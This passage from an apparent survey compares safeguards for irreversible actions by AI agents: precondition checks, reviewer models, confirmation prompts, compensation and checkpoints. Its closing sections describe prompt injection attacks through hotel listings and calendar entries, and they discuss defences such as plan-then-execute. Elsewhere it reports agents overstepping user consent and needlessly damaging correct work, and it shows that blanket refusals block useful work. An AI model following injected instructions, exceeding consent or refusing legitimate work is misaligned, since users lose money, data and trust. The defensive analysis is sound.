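The rules differ only in how they treat undecided facts. The rover may reach for a spare part in its recorded slot, because finding the slot empty wastes only a few seconds. Before it hands over cargo, it must know that it has the right item and that the destination is free. If an attempt based on a guess fails, the rover must check that fact before relying on it again.

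Under these rules, the trip agent could reserve a refundable hotel room assuming the user is free, but it would have to read the calendar before buying the ticket.

### Finding the cheapest checks

When the model proposes an irreversible action with a set $U$ of undecided preconditions, the program looks for the cheapest checks that settle all of them. At mission time $t$, their total cost is

$$c^*(U,t) = \min_{\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(\sigma_i)$$

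where each $\sigma_i$ is a check and $c(\sigma_i)$ is the time it takes. Together the checks must cover everything in $U$, and each must start before its deadline. One check may settle several facts. For example, reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds and shows both whether a stand is occupied and which item is on it. Asking Earth for permission takes 308.5 seconds, and the rover has to ask early enough to get the reply before Earth sinks below the horizon.

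Few facts are undecided at any one time, so the program can try every combination. If no combination meets the deadlines, the rover stops and reports which action it can't safely take. Huang and colleagues call this a certified hold.

### What the three theorems guarantee

According to Theorem 1, the rover never takes an irreversible action with a false precondition, regardless of what the model proposes or how wrong the inventory record is. The proof is that the table is correct at the start and every update keeps it correct, so any precondition it lists as true is true.

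The theorem assumes that conclusive readings are accurate, that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that nothing changes between the last reading and the action. The last assumption may be hard for a software agent to meet, because a colleague can add a meeting just after the agent reads the calendar. The theorem also covers only written preconditions. If the ticket tool's description doesn't require the user to be free, the agent can meet every listed precondition and still buy a useless ticket.

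Theorem 2 gives the minimum effort that any agent must put into finding missing facts if it works from the same kind of table and insists on verified preconditions. AKR's checks take only this minimum unless an ordinary action could settle a fact with less effort than a dedicated check. In the full physics simulation, 17 of the 19 sets of checks before irreversible actions took only the minimum, each with a single 5.7-second reading.

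The minimum leaves out the time it takes to get ready for a check, which can be long if the agent thinks of the check late. In one mission, the rover had already picked up its cargo when it needed to read a serial plate, which it can do only with an empty gripper. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes.

Under Theorem 3, every run ends with probability one in either a verified goal or a certified hold. This requires that the planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists, that actions sometimes succeed, and that a valid plan exists from every state the rover reaches. The last condition rules out dead ends, and nobody can prove that a language model meets the first. The safety guarantee in Theorem 1 doesn't depend on either of these conditions.

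### Results with accurate observations

In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate observations, AKR took no hazardous actions (irreversible actions with a false precondition), even when every inventory entry was wrong or when the researchers sabotaged every plan that contained an irreversible action. The rate was 7% under the FF-Replan rule, which lets any action run unless a precondition is known to be false.

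Huang and colleagues also tested a fully cautious rule, which requires verified preconditions before every action. Like AKR, it prevented all hazardous actions, so AKR lost no safety by relying on guesses before reversible actions. In the physics simulation, where the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planned the missions, the median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission with AKR, and 1.50 times as long with the fully cautious rule. Including the time for planning calls to the model would widen the gap, since a median run needed 744 seconds of them with AKR and 1,080 with full caution.

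Full caution can also make an agent get stuck. The fully cautious rover ran out of planning calls in more than 300 trials, nearly always when it was unsure what its gripper held. It needed an empty gripper or a free stand to find out, but it wouldn't put anything down without first verifying that it could. AKR avoids this problem because putting an item down is reversible.

The checks were also needed when nobody sabotaged the plans. In 58 runs, the language model itself proposed 19 irreversible actions with undecided preconditions, and the researchers inserted four more. AKR held back all 23. Under the FF-Replan rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous.

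### When the observations are wrong

In further trials, the researchers made each reading wrong with a fixed probability. AKR took no hazardous action in 5,000 trials at error rates up to 2%. It took hazardous actions in two of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5%, and in four of 1,000 at 10%. In the physics simulation, 0.72% of the readings were wrong. Most wrong readings do no harm because they don't concern a precondition of an irreversible action.

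However, these trials were fairly easy. The inventory was accurate and nobody tampered with the plans, so the planner proposed few bad actions that a wrong reading could let through. The reading errors were also independent. But a language model that misreads the time zone of a calendar entry will probably misread it again, so repeating the same check may not help.

A related design for software agents, *MemTX* (2026), blocks irreversible calls until the agent has committed the beliefs behind them. A refund, for example, must wait until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible. This stops the agent from acting on a tentative belief, but a wrong belief can still cause harm once the agent has committed it.

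### A second model reviews each change

AKR makes a new observation before an irreversible action. An agent can also ask a better model to review what it has already seen. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, describe a system called SpecAgent that does this to save time and money. It works as follows:

1. A small model works through the task and runs calls that only read information, such as looking up an order.
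2. When it wants to change something, the system holds the call.
3. A large model reads the history and the latest steps, and accepts them up to the first one it considers unjustified.
4. If it accepts them all, the held call runs. Otherwise the system discards the rest, and the large model supplies a better next step.

If the small model makes six or eight steps in a row that only read (the limit depends on the benchmark), the system accepts them without review. When it reviews steps, the large model checks only whether they are reasonable, not whether it would have chosen the same ones. It can read a whole batch in one pass, which is much faster than writing every step.

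The table compares the small model (Qwen3.5-4B), the large model (Qwen3.5-397B) and SpecAgent, which combines them. The first two benchmarks simulate customer service, AutomationBench contains business workflows, and VitaBench contains food-delivery tasks. Success rates are in percent.

| Tasks | Small model | Large model | SpecAgent | Seconds per task, large model → SpecAgent | Calls to the large model |
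|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 80.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 305 → 126 | 13.8 → 3.1 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 80.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 162 → 88 | 13.1 → 3.1 |
| AutomationBench | 6.8 | 15.2 | 10.5 | 307 → 175 | 17.4 → 11.8 |
| VitaBench | 34.0 | 48.0 | 44.5 | 197 → 135 | 21.9 → 8.2 |

SpecAgent nearly matched the large model in customer service, where the small model was already competent. It closed less than half of the gap between the two models on AutomationBench, where the large model rejected more of the small model's steps. SpecAgent also did 30–87% more arithmetic than the large model alone, because the large model rereads the history at each review. The time savings therefore depend on hardware that spends most of its time moving data.

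In another test, the small model ran locally and the large one in the cloud. With three different large models, SpecAgent cut the API bill by 19–41% and closed 53–75% of the gap in success, but it didn't save much time and was sometimes slower.

Wang and colleagues found that reviewing more often lowered the success rate on the retail tasks. In one version, they also held replies to the customer for review. In another, the large model reviewed every batch, including those that only read data. Both versions more than tripled the calls to the large model and took longer than using the large model alone. This supports placing the checks at actions that change something. However, the tests measured completed tasks, not how many harmful changes the reviews prevented.

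For the trip agent, a reviewer could detect a calendar clash that the small model read but did not act on. If the small model never opened the calendar, the reviewer would have to detect the omission and replace the purchase with a calendar check. SpecAgent allows this replacement but does not guarantee it. AKR would require the calendar check if someone had listed free dates as a precondition for the purchase.

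### Refusing outright

A simpler safeguard is to refuse any action that cannot be undone. For *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) listed by hand which tools undo the effects of which others. Before each change, their system looks for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse it. An exact reversal can score up to 1, a partial one such as cancelling for a fee scores less, and an effect with no remedy scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses any action that scores below 0.80.

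Refusing irreversible actions improved the average reward on τ²-bench in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task set. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 (on a scale up to 1), while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the retail tasks, the two strongest lost more than 0.2. A capable agent probably has a good reason for most of its irreversible actions, so refusing them blocks useful work. For example, a trip agent that can never buy a non-refundable ticket may fail to book the trip.

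### Putting irreversible steps last

An agent can often reorder its plan to take irreversible steps as late as possible. A single check may then cover several of them, and the agent can still change the plan based on what it learns before taking them. If the trip plan had put buying the ticket first, the agent could have moved that step after the calendar check without affecting any other step. It couldn't send the email before buying the ticket, because the email contains the flight details.

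The agent can also prepare an irreversible step early and delay only its execution. *Cordon* (2026), a design for tool-using agents, treats an external effect as committed when the agent sends it to a person or service, so the agent can still rewrite an email before sending it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) similarly proposes holding reversible changes, such as file edits, in memory until the operation succeeds. It sends irreversible calls through a separate procedure.

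An action can become more expensive or impossible while the agent waits. Suppose an agent is considering a nonrefundable $400 ticket, and there is a 10% chance that a new meeting will rule out the trip within the next two days. Buying now carries an expected loss of $40, so the agent should wait if the fare is likely to rise by less than that. If only two seats are left, it may have to buy now.

Waiting may also delay the agent less than expected, because it can do other work in the meantime. In the lunar mission that requires permission from Earth, the reply takes 308.5 seconds. The rover used that time for reversible work, such as taking the failed module out of the broken unit. The median successful run took only about 113 seconds longer under AKR than under the FF-Replan rule, which didn't wait. This figure is rough because there were only three runs of each kind.

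### Asking the user to confirm

Many agents ask the user before doing something risky, but people quickly stop reading the questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but the decline suggests that people become less likely to reject a dangerous command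 as they see more prompts.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a model decide instead. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they engage more with plans than with permission requests. Users also see a plan before the agent has done anything.

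Agents can also keep people's attention by asking for approval less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls by agents that the company's customers run. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would interrupt the user less than once per 100 calls on average. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, though, and agents that handle bookings or correspondence would probably need to ask more often.

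Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often while it works. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interrupting works well when the user can revert the mistake, such as a bad edit, but it comes too late once the agent has sent an email.

### What the approver can see

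A confirmation prompt that shows only the purchase call doesn't help the user notice the calendar clash, because the call contains a flight number and a price that both look fine. *Cordon* points out that the evidence for or against an action may be spread over several earlier steps. An approver who sees the same thing after a safe history as after an unsafe one can't reliably tell them apart. The trip agent's prompt should therefore include what the agent found in the calendar.

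Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model that approves actions sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but is deliberately not shown the agent's reasoning or the tools' output. This makes it harder for the agent, or for instructions hidden in a web page, to persuade the model to approve an action. But such a model would also not see the contents of the user's calendar. Anthropic has since given auto mode's approver some facts about the environment, such as whether there is uncommitted work before a command that could discard it.

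Judging consent is also hard. Anthropic tested an early version of the approver on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the approver missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

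### Who decides what is irreversible?

Except for reviewing every action, all of these safeguards depend on someone labelling the risky actions correctly. AKR's guarantee holds only for the two actions that Huang and colleagues listed as irreversible. They counted picking up and placing items as reversible, but the rover dropped an item in 10 of 196 attempts, and it can't pick anything up from the ground. Five of the 58 AKR runs failed after an item ended up where the rover couldn't retrieve it.

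Developers can label tools in advance with little effort. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives each tool one of four labels: it only computes something, only reads, makes a change that the agent can correct later, or makes a change that nobody can undo. The scheme resembles the four classes of Zhai and colleagues. However, two developers may not choose the same label for the same tool.

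In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) labelled 536 real tools on a five-level scale from no effect to irreversible. Many tools already carry hints from their developers about whether they only read or may destroy something. For 118 of the 481 tools with usable hints, the hints implied a different class from the researchers' label. If an agent had to ask before making any change worse than an exactly reversible one, the hints and labels would disagree about 61 tools. For 20 of these, the hints would let through a call that the labels would stop.

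The researchers' labels are uncertain too. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He agreed with only 75, and chose a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for six. The sample deliberately included every tool in two of the middle classes, which are probably the hardest to judge. Some disagreements were about whether a change still counts as reversible once an outsider might have seen it.

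Waghmare and Sufi also found labels that were right in one situation and wrong in another. The standard way of undoing a commit in Git, a program that records versions of files, worked for ordinary commits but lost information when a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost unsaved text from a richer editor.

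An agent can sometimes check whether an action is reversible before taking it. For the rover, removing a module is irreversible only if the unit is on, and AKR can determine which case applies because it reads the power state before every action. A trip agent could likewise read a hotel's cancellation deadline before treating a reservation as reversible.

### Commands that hide what they do

Shell commands are especially hard to label because their effects depend on the contents of files they refer to. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to rebuild a project. The command deletes temporary files in one folder, but deletes the source code and its history in another folder where the instructions are written differently.

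The Caper system runs the agent's command in a sealed copy of the working environment, without network access, rather than trying to predict its effects. It records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and a model compares this record with what the user asked for. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and returns the reason to the agent.

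The study uses 102 purpose-built tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version that looks the same from the outside. The table shows selected results as percentages.

| Safeguard | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| Caper's approver without the record of effects | 17.6 | 61.8 |
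| Caper | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Without the record, the approver could prevent harm only by also blocking most harmless commands. Auto mode did far worse here than in Anthropic's study because the danger wasn't visible in the command, and because Wu and colleagues ran it with other companies' models.

On SABER, a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the rate of harm fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with Caper, 48.6% compared with 57.4%, because it more often declined a task or stopped to ask. Caper's method doesn't work for actions outside the sealed copy, such as buying a plane ticket. A malicious program might detect the test and run harmlessly until it is used for real.

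### When reading has side effects

Even a read can have effects the agent can't undo. If a web address contains private data, opening the page can disclose that data to whoever runs the site. A database command that starts with "SELECT" is usually a read, but it can call a function that changes records. Wang and colleagues note that an outside service may keep a log of SpecAgent's lookups even after the agent has discarded them. Their system also sends replies to customers without review, even though the replies can't be unsent.

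Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless a developer has approved the destination. They applied it to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule would have stopped all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simple division into reads and writes would have stopped 18. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, only nine more than the simple rule. The whole improvement came from treating web pages as a possible way for data to leak.

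On an unfamiliar website, an agent has even less information about what its actions will do, as Claude Haiku 4.5's accidental form submissions showed. A button marked "Continue" could open another page or complete a purchase. Waghmare and Sufi's program puts any call it doesn't recognise in the most severe class. This is sensible if the call is then checked automatically. If a check costs four cents and a mistake costs $400, the check is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the mistake is more than one in 10,000. The approach works less well if the agent has to ask the user about every unfamiliar button.

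## How much can undoing and compensating recover?

Zhai and colleagues distinguish between what an agent remembers and what it has changed in the world. The program around the model can always roll back the agent's memory by deleting the latest entries from the log. But if the trip agent has bought a ticket, deleting the entry does not undo the purchase.

Rolling back only the agent's memory can make things worse. If the program cuts the log back to before the hotel reservation, the agent no longer knows it has a room and may reserve a second one. To recover properly, the agent has to deal with the effects of its actions and then plan from an accurate account of what remains.

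### Sagas

Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1980s. A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, which either succeeds completely or leaves no trace. To guarantee this, it may have to lock the data until the transaction ends, which holds up everyone else if the transaction takes hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, $T_1, \ldots, T_n$, with compensating transactions to make up for a partial run. If $T_{j+1}$ fails, the system runs

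$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

where $C_i$ compensates for $T_i$. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose the trip agent also has to hire a car, and this time the airline allows cancellation for a fee. The agent completes three steps before it finds that no cars are left.

| Step | Paid | Compensation | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the hotel | $220 | Cancel free of charge | $220 |
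| Buy the ticket | $400 | Cancel for a $150 fee | $250 |
| Email the itinerary | – | Send a correction | – |
| Hire a car | Fails | – | – |

The saga sends the correction and cancels the ticket and the hotel. The user gets back $470 of the $620 and has no trip. If the ticket were non-refundable, the user would get back only $220.

Undoing everything is often the wrong response to a failed step. For example, taking a $60 taxi is cheaper than paying $150 to abandon the trip. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a customer who has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. It recommends offering another hotel and letting the customer decide whether to cancel the flights. The guide also notes that steps don't always have to be undone in exact reverse order. If free hotel cancellation ends in ten minutes, the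 agent should probably cancel the hotel first.

A saga also lets other people see the unfinished work. While the agent holds the last room, another traveller may find the hotel full and book elsewhere. Cancelling the reservation frees the room but doesn't bring that traveller back.

### Sagas for language model agents

A conventional saga requires a developer to write the steps and their compensations in advance, but a language model agent chooses its steps as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, handle this by keeping a log of every tool call. When a call fails, their system does the following:

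1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, it goes backwards through the log and compensates for each completed call.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone.

Developers can specify that "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight", or the system can ask a model to find the matching tool.

In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the set of simulated customer service tasks, RAC succeeded on 97% of airline tasks, compared with 82% for an ordinary ReAct agent. The success rate rose from 90% to 100% on retail tasks and from 45% to 99% on telecom tasks. Declining a task without leaving side effects also counted as a success. These gains include the benefit of retries and alternative tools, so they don't show how much compensation contributed.

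In another test, which isolates compensation better, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it must cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The ordinary agent failed every time. Three runs per model are too few to rank the models, but the failures show that a recovery log doesn't guarantee a clean result.

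Perera and colleagues also tested *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that plans the whole workflow and its compensations in advance. It succeeded in one of the three runs with Gemini and none with GPT-5.4. On a scheduling task with no solution and no effort limit, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations over ten rounds of replanning before it stopped. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code didn't run until the researchers repaired it.

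If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is sensible for a search, but RAC does the same for an email if nobody has listed "send a correction" as its compensation. The rollback would then cancel the hotel and the ticket but leave the email's recipients expecting a visitor.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

To compensate for an action, an agent has to determine whether the action took effect. If it submits payment for a ticket and the connection drops before the airline's confirmation arrives, it gets an error whether or not the purchase went through.

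*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 simulated business tasks. Without faults, the agents completed the tasks in 84% of runs. When the researchers let an action succeed but suppressed its confirmation, the agents recovered in only 47% of the cases that they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying produced a duplicate effect in 53% of trials, and in 60% of trials on a subscription renewal task.

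A common way to prevent duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Adding keys lowered the duplicate rate only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services supported them. On those three, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. If a service doesn't support keys, the agent should look up its bookings before it retries or cancels.

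### How the Revision Absorber works

An agent may also have to undo work because the user changes the task. The Revision Absorber of Zhai and colleagues handles such changes while the agent is working. It needs a record of the agent's actions so far, each labelled with one of the paper's four reversibility classes.

1. Go through the actions from first to last. For each compensable or irreversible action, ask a language model whether it still fits the revised task.
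2. Stop at the first one that doesn't, and call its position $i_{\text{bad}}$. If they all fit, there is nothing to undo.
3. Set the rollback point to $k^* = i_{\text{bad}} - 1$, just before the conflict.
4. Go through every action after $k^*$. Reverse it if it is reversible, compensate for it if it is compensable, and call a separate fallback routine if it is irreversible.
5. Cut the agent's context back to what it was at step $k^*$.
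6. Write a new plan from the shortened context, the current state of the world and the revised task.

Suppose the trip agent has completed its usual five steps when the user asks to travel a week later. The first two steps only read information, and the refundable hotel reservation is reversible, so the algorithm checks none of them. The ticket is the first conflict, so the rollback point is after step three. The algorithm cancels the ticket for $150 and sends a correction to the people who received the itinerary. It then plans the rest of the trip, keeping the earlier calendar check in the context.

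Unlike a saga, the published algorithm compensates for actions in the order they were taken. That is harmless here but can fail when a later action depends on an earlier one. If the agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the algorithm would try to delete the folder while the file was still inside.

### When the rollback point is optimal

Zhai and colleagues prove that no other rollback point that fits the revised task is cheaper than $k^*$. The total cost of rolling back to point $k$ is

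$$F(k) = U(k) + W(k)$$

where $U(k)$ is the cost of compensating for the actions after $k$ and $W(k)$ is the cost of the work thrown away. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The actions up to a rollback point fit the revised task exactly when all the compensable and irreversible ones among them do.
- Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Rolling back further never wastes less work.

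The proof is short. A later rollback point would keep the conflicting action, and an earlier one would cost at least as much.

The trip example violates the first assumption. The hotel reservation is for the wrong week, but the algorithm never checks it because it is reversible. The reservation stays in place unless the model corrects it while writing the new plan. Zhai and colleagues defend the assumption as a reasonable approximation because a capable model can often work out what to change. A safer version would check every action that changed something.

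They also point out that the second assumption fails if undoing several actions together earns a discount. For example, a travel site might charge $150 to cancel a flight alone but nothing to cancel the flight and the hotel as a package. Rolling back one step further would then save $150, but the agent would have to reserve a hotel again.

A larger limitation of the theorem is that it only compares points in the history and assumes that the agent undoes everything after the point it picks. Suppose the agent reserves a hotel with a $50 cancellation fee and then buys the $400 ticket, and the user asks for a different hotel on the same dates. The Absorber cancels both bookings for $200 in fees and has to buy the ticket again, perhaps at a higher price. Replacing only the hotel would cost $50 in fees. The agent faces the same choice as when it decides whether to repair a plan or write a new one,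 except that it has already paid for some of the steps.

### What StreamBench measured

Zhai and colleagues tested the Absorber on StreamBench, where they also varied the reversibility ratio. Its simulated tasks are planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The user changes the task partway through, for instance by replacing an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue. The researchers compared five ways of responding to the change, with 144 runs each, using DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. A separate instance of a DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5. Wasted actions are those the agent took before the change and then discarded.

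| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted actions | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revised task from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137 |
| Continue with the revised task, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110 |

The Absorber did about as well as a full restart and discarded far less work, but it used 17% more tokens. Even a full restart scored well below an agent that knew the revised task from the start, so undoing recovered only part of the performance lost when the task changed.

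Undoing helped with only some types of change. When the user only added a requirement, such as inviting another team, continuing scored 3.63 and the Absorber 3.60. The Absorber's advantage was greatest when the user tightened a requirement, for example by setting a maximum budget, with a score of 2.72 compared with 1.92 for continuing.

The low number of wasted actions is largely due to the test's design. The change always arrived right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. The Absorber therefore rarely had more than one action to undo, and the benchmark never tested the case where it cancels a good ticket along with a bad hotel.

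Some of the quality figures are also hard to reconcile. The researchers group the scores by the share of tools that are reversible or change nothing, and the average scores for continuing in the four groups are 3.70, 2.78, 2.96 and 2.92. These can't average to the 2.78 reported overall unless every run was in the lowest-scoring group. The Absorber beats continuing in only one of the four groups.

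The result didn't carry over well to other models either. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a full restart and 2.08 for ignoring the change. A weaker agent may struggle to continue from a half-undone task, in which case a full restart is worth the extra work.

The tools were simulated, so no real airline had to accept a cancellation. The test also covers only changes that the user announces, and an agent usually gets no such message when it has made a mistake.

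### Recovering from the agent's own mistakes

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied mistakes that agents had made on their own in three existing benchmarks. In one case, an agent enabled roaming on the wrong phone line and the system reported success. The researchers restored the situation just after each of 129 such mistakes and had 12 models continue from there. A complete recovery required correcting the mistake, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. In the customer service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the mistake.

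The table shows the rate of complete recovery, in percent, for the best model and for all 12 together. GPT-6.1-sol ran on 75 of the 129 situations.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol | All models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 15 | 2 |
| Told which action was wrong | 16 | 2 |
| Given a repair plan | 27 | 5 |

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues found a working fix for 57 of these mistakes and proved that 15 had none. They could do neither for the remaining 57. The agents often failed even when a fix existed. On the customer service and function-calling tasks with a known fix, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a repair plan, and six of the 12 models completed fewer than 10%.

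The researchers also traced 30 runs state by state to find when the mistake became impossible to correct. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. Noticing the error one step later would not have helped in those nine, but a check before the action might have. In 14 other runs, the agent could still have corrected the mistake at the end of the run.

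An agent can complete a task and still leave damage unrepaired. In AppWorld, where agents work in simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the final test left the original mistake in place. In some of these runs, the user had paid twice.

Undoing an action needs as much care as taking it, because agents may also undo things that were right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents falsely accused of an error often damage correct work while trying to fix it. In tests with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, this over-correction fell by about 72% when a gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed again.

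### Checkpoints and what escapes them

An agent that edits files can avoid most of this trouble by saving a checkpoint and returning to it. *Cordon* uses checkpoints and also delays external effects. The agent edits a shadow copy of its workspace, where it can read its own changes but nobody else can. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. If the whole task passes validation, the system applies the edits and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

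In a test with five scripted failures, Cordon rolled back every bad step, taking a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent passed all 15 checks of whether it could resume its work. This success rate is much higher than any recovery rate for compensation, but it applies only to local changes that the system controls. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only record the release, and any repair has to come from compensation.

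Even a local checkpoint can be incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that many coding agents restore their files but not running programs. A server that loaded an agent's faulty settings may keep using them after the agent restores the settings file.

Restoring a checkpoint can't reverse a payment or unsend a message, because the agent doesn't control the bank account or the inbox that received it. A refund can return the money, but it may arrive after the user has missed a rent payment. A correction works best if the recipient reads it before acting on the original message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

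Leaked secrets are even harder to undo. *Cordon* gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage and reads a log containing an API key, a password that programs use. The agent prepares to post a summary of the log to a team's chat channel. If the key leaks, restoring the workspace removes the agent's copy but not anyone else's. The owner can revoke the key to make the copies useless, though somebody may already have used it. A leaked medical diagnosis or confidential salary can't be revoked at all.

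Restoring an earlier state can also destroy other people's work. If the agent changes a shared budget and a colleague then adds 12 rows, restoring the checkpoint deletes those rows. In its guide, Microsoft therefore warns against simply restoring the original state where others may have made changes. The agent has to reverse only its own edits, which is difficult if the colleague calculated the new rows from the agent's wrong figures. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists a related problem as unsolved: when several agents work at the same time, undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

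*Mnemosyne* (2026) blocks any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on a cancelled one. If a company has scheduled a delivery for an order, the agent can't cancel the order and leave the delivery in place. This keeps the records consistent, but it covers only dependencies inside the system. If a client has bought a $300 train ticket to meet the user, no record shows the trip agent that cancelling will waste the client's money.

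## Does fixing the plan early protect an agent from injected instructions?

An agent that corrects its plan using what it reads in a web page, an email or a calendar also gives whoever wrote that text a chance to change the plan. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An agent can avoid much of this risk by fixing its plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. But then it can't replan freely when it finds a real problem, such as the calendar clash.

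### Control flow and data flow

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things an attacker might change. The control flow is which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. The data flow is the values used in those calls and conditions. An attacker who takes over the control flow can make the agent do things the user never asked for. An attacker who can change only the data flow is limited to the steps already in the plan, but can still make them go wrong.

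*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a booking assistant much like the trip agent. A hotel's description might contain instructions to always pick that hotel, take an expensive suite, or copy the user's data into the booking form. Suppose the trip agent fixes its five steps before it reads any such text, and ordinary code allows only those steps to run.

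| What the attacker wants | Does the fixed plan prevent it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| An email to a stranger with the user's calendar | Yes | – |
| A second plane ticket | Yes | – |
| A more expensive hotel | No | A price limit from the user |
| The itinerary sent to the wrong address | Only if the user supplied the address | A list of allowed recipients |
| Free dates that look busy | No | Asking the user before changing dates |

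The email is a borderline case. Hidden text can't change the client's address if the user typed it in, but if the plan takes the address from a calendar entry, anyone who can send the user an invitation may be able to redirect the email.

The timing of the plan matters more than its length. If an agent reads ten web pages before writing a complete plan, hidden text on any of those pages may have shaped the plan. The whole-plan agents of Otani and colleagues have a similar weakness whenever they replan after a failed call.

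### Plan-then-execute as a defence

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a strict principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Their plan-then-execute pattern applies part of this principle:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls.
2. Ordinary code runs the calls in order.
3. The results can fill in blanks in later calls, but can't add, remove or reorder calls.

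For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

The protection is weaker if the tools are very general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a plan that only finds and moves files. An injection could still make the agent find confidential files and move them to a public drive, without using any tool outside the plan.

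Two stricter patterns keep the planner from seeing untrusted text. In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a whole program in advance, and the program calls the quarantined model to interpret untrusted text.

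### Taking tools away

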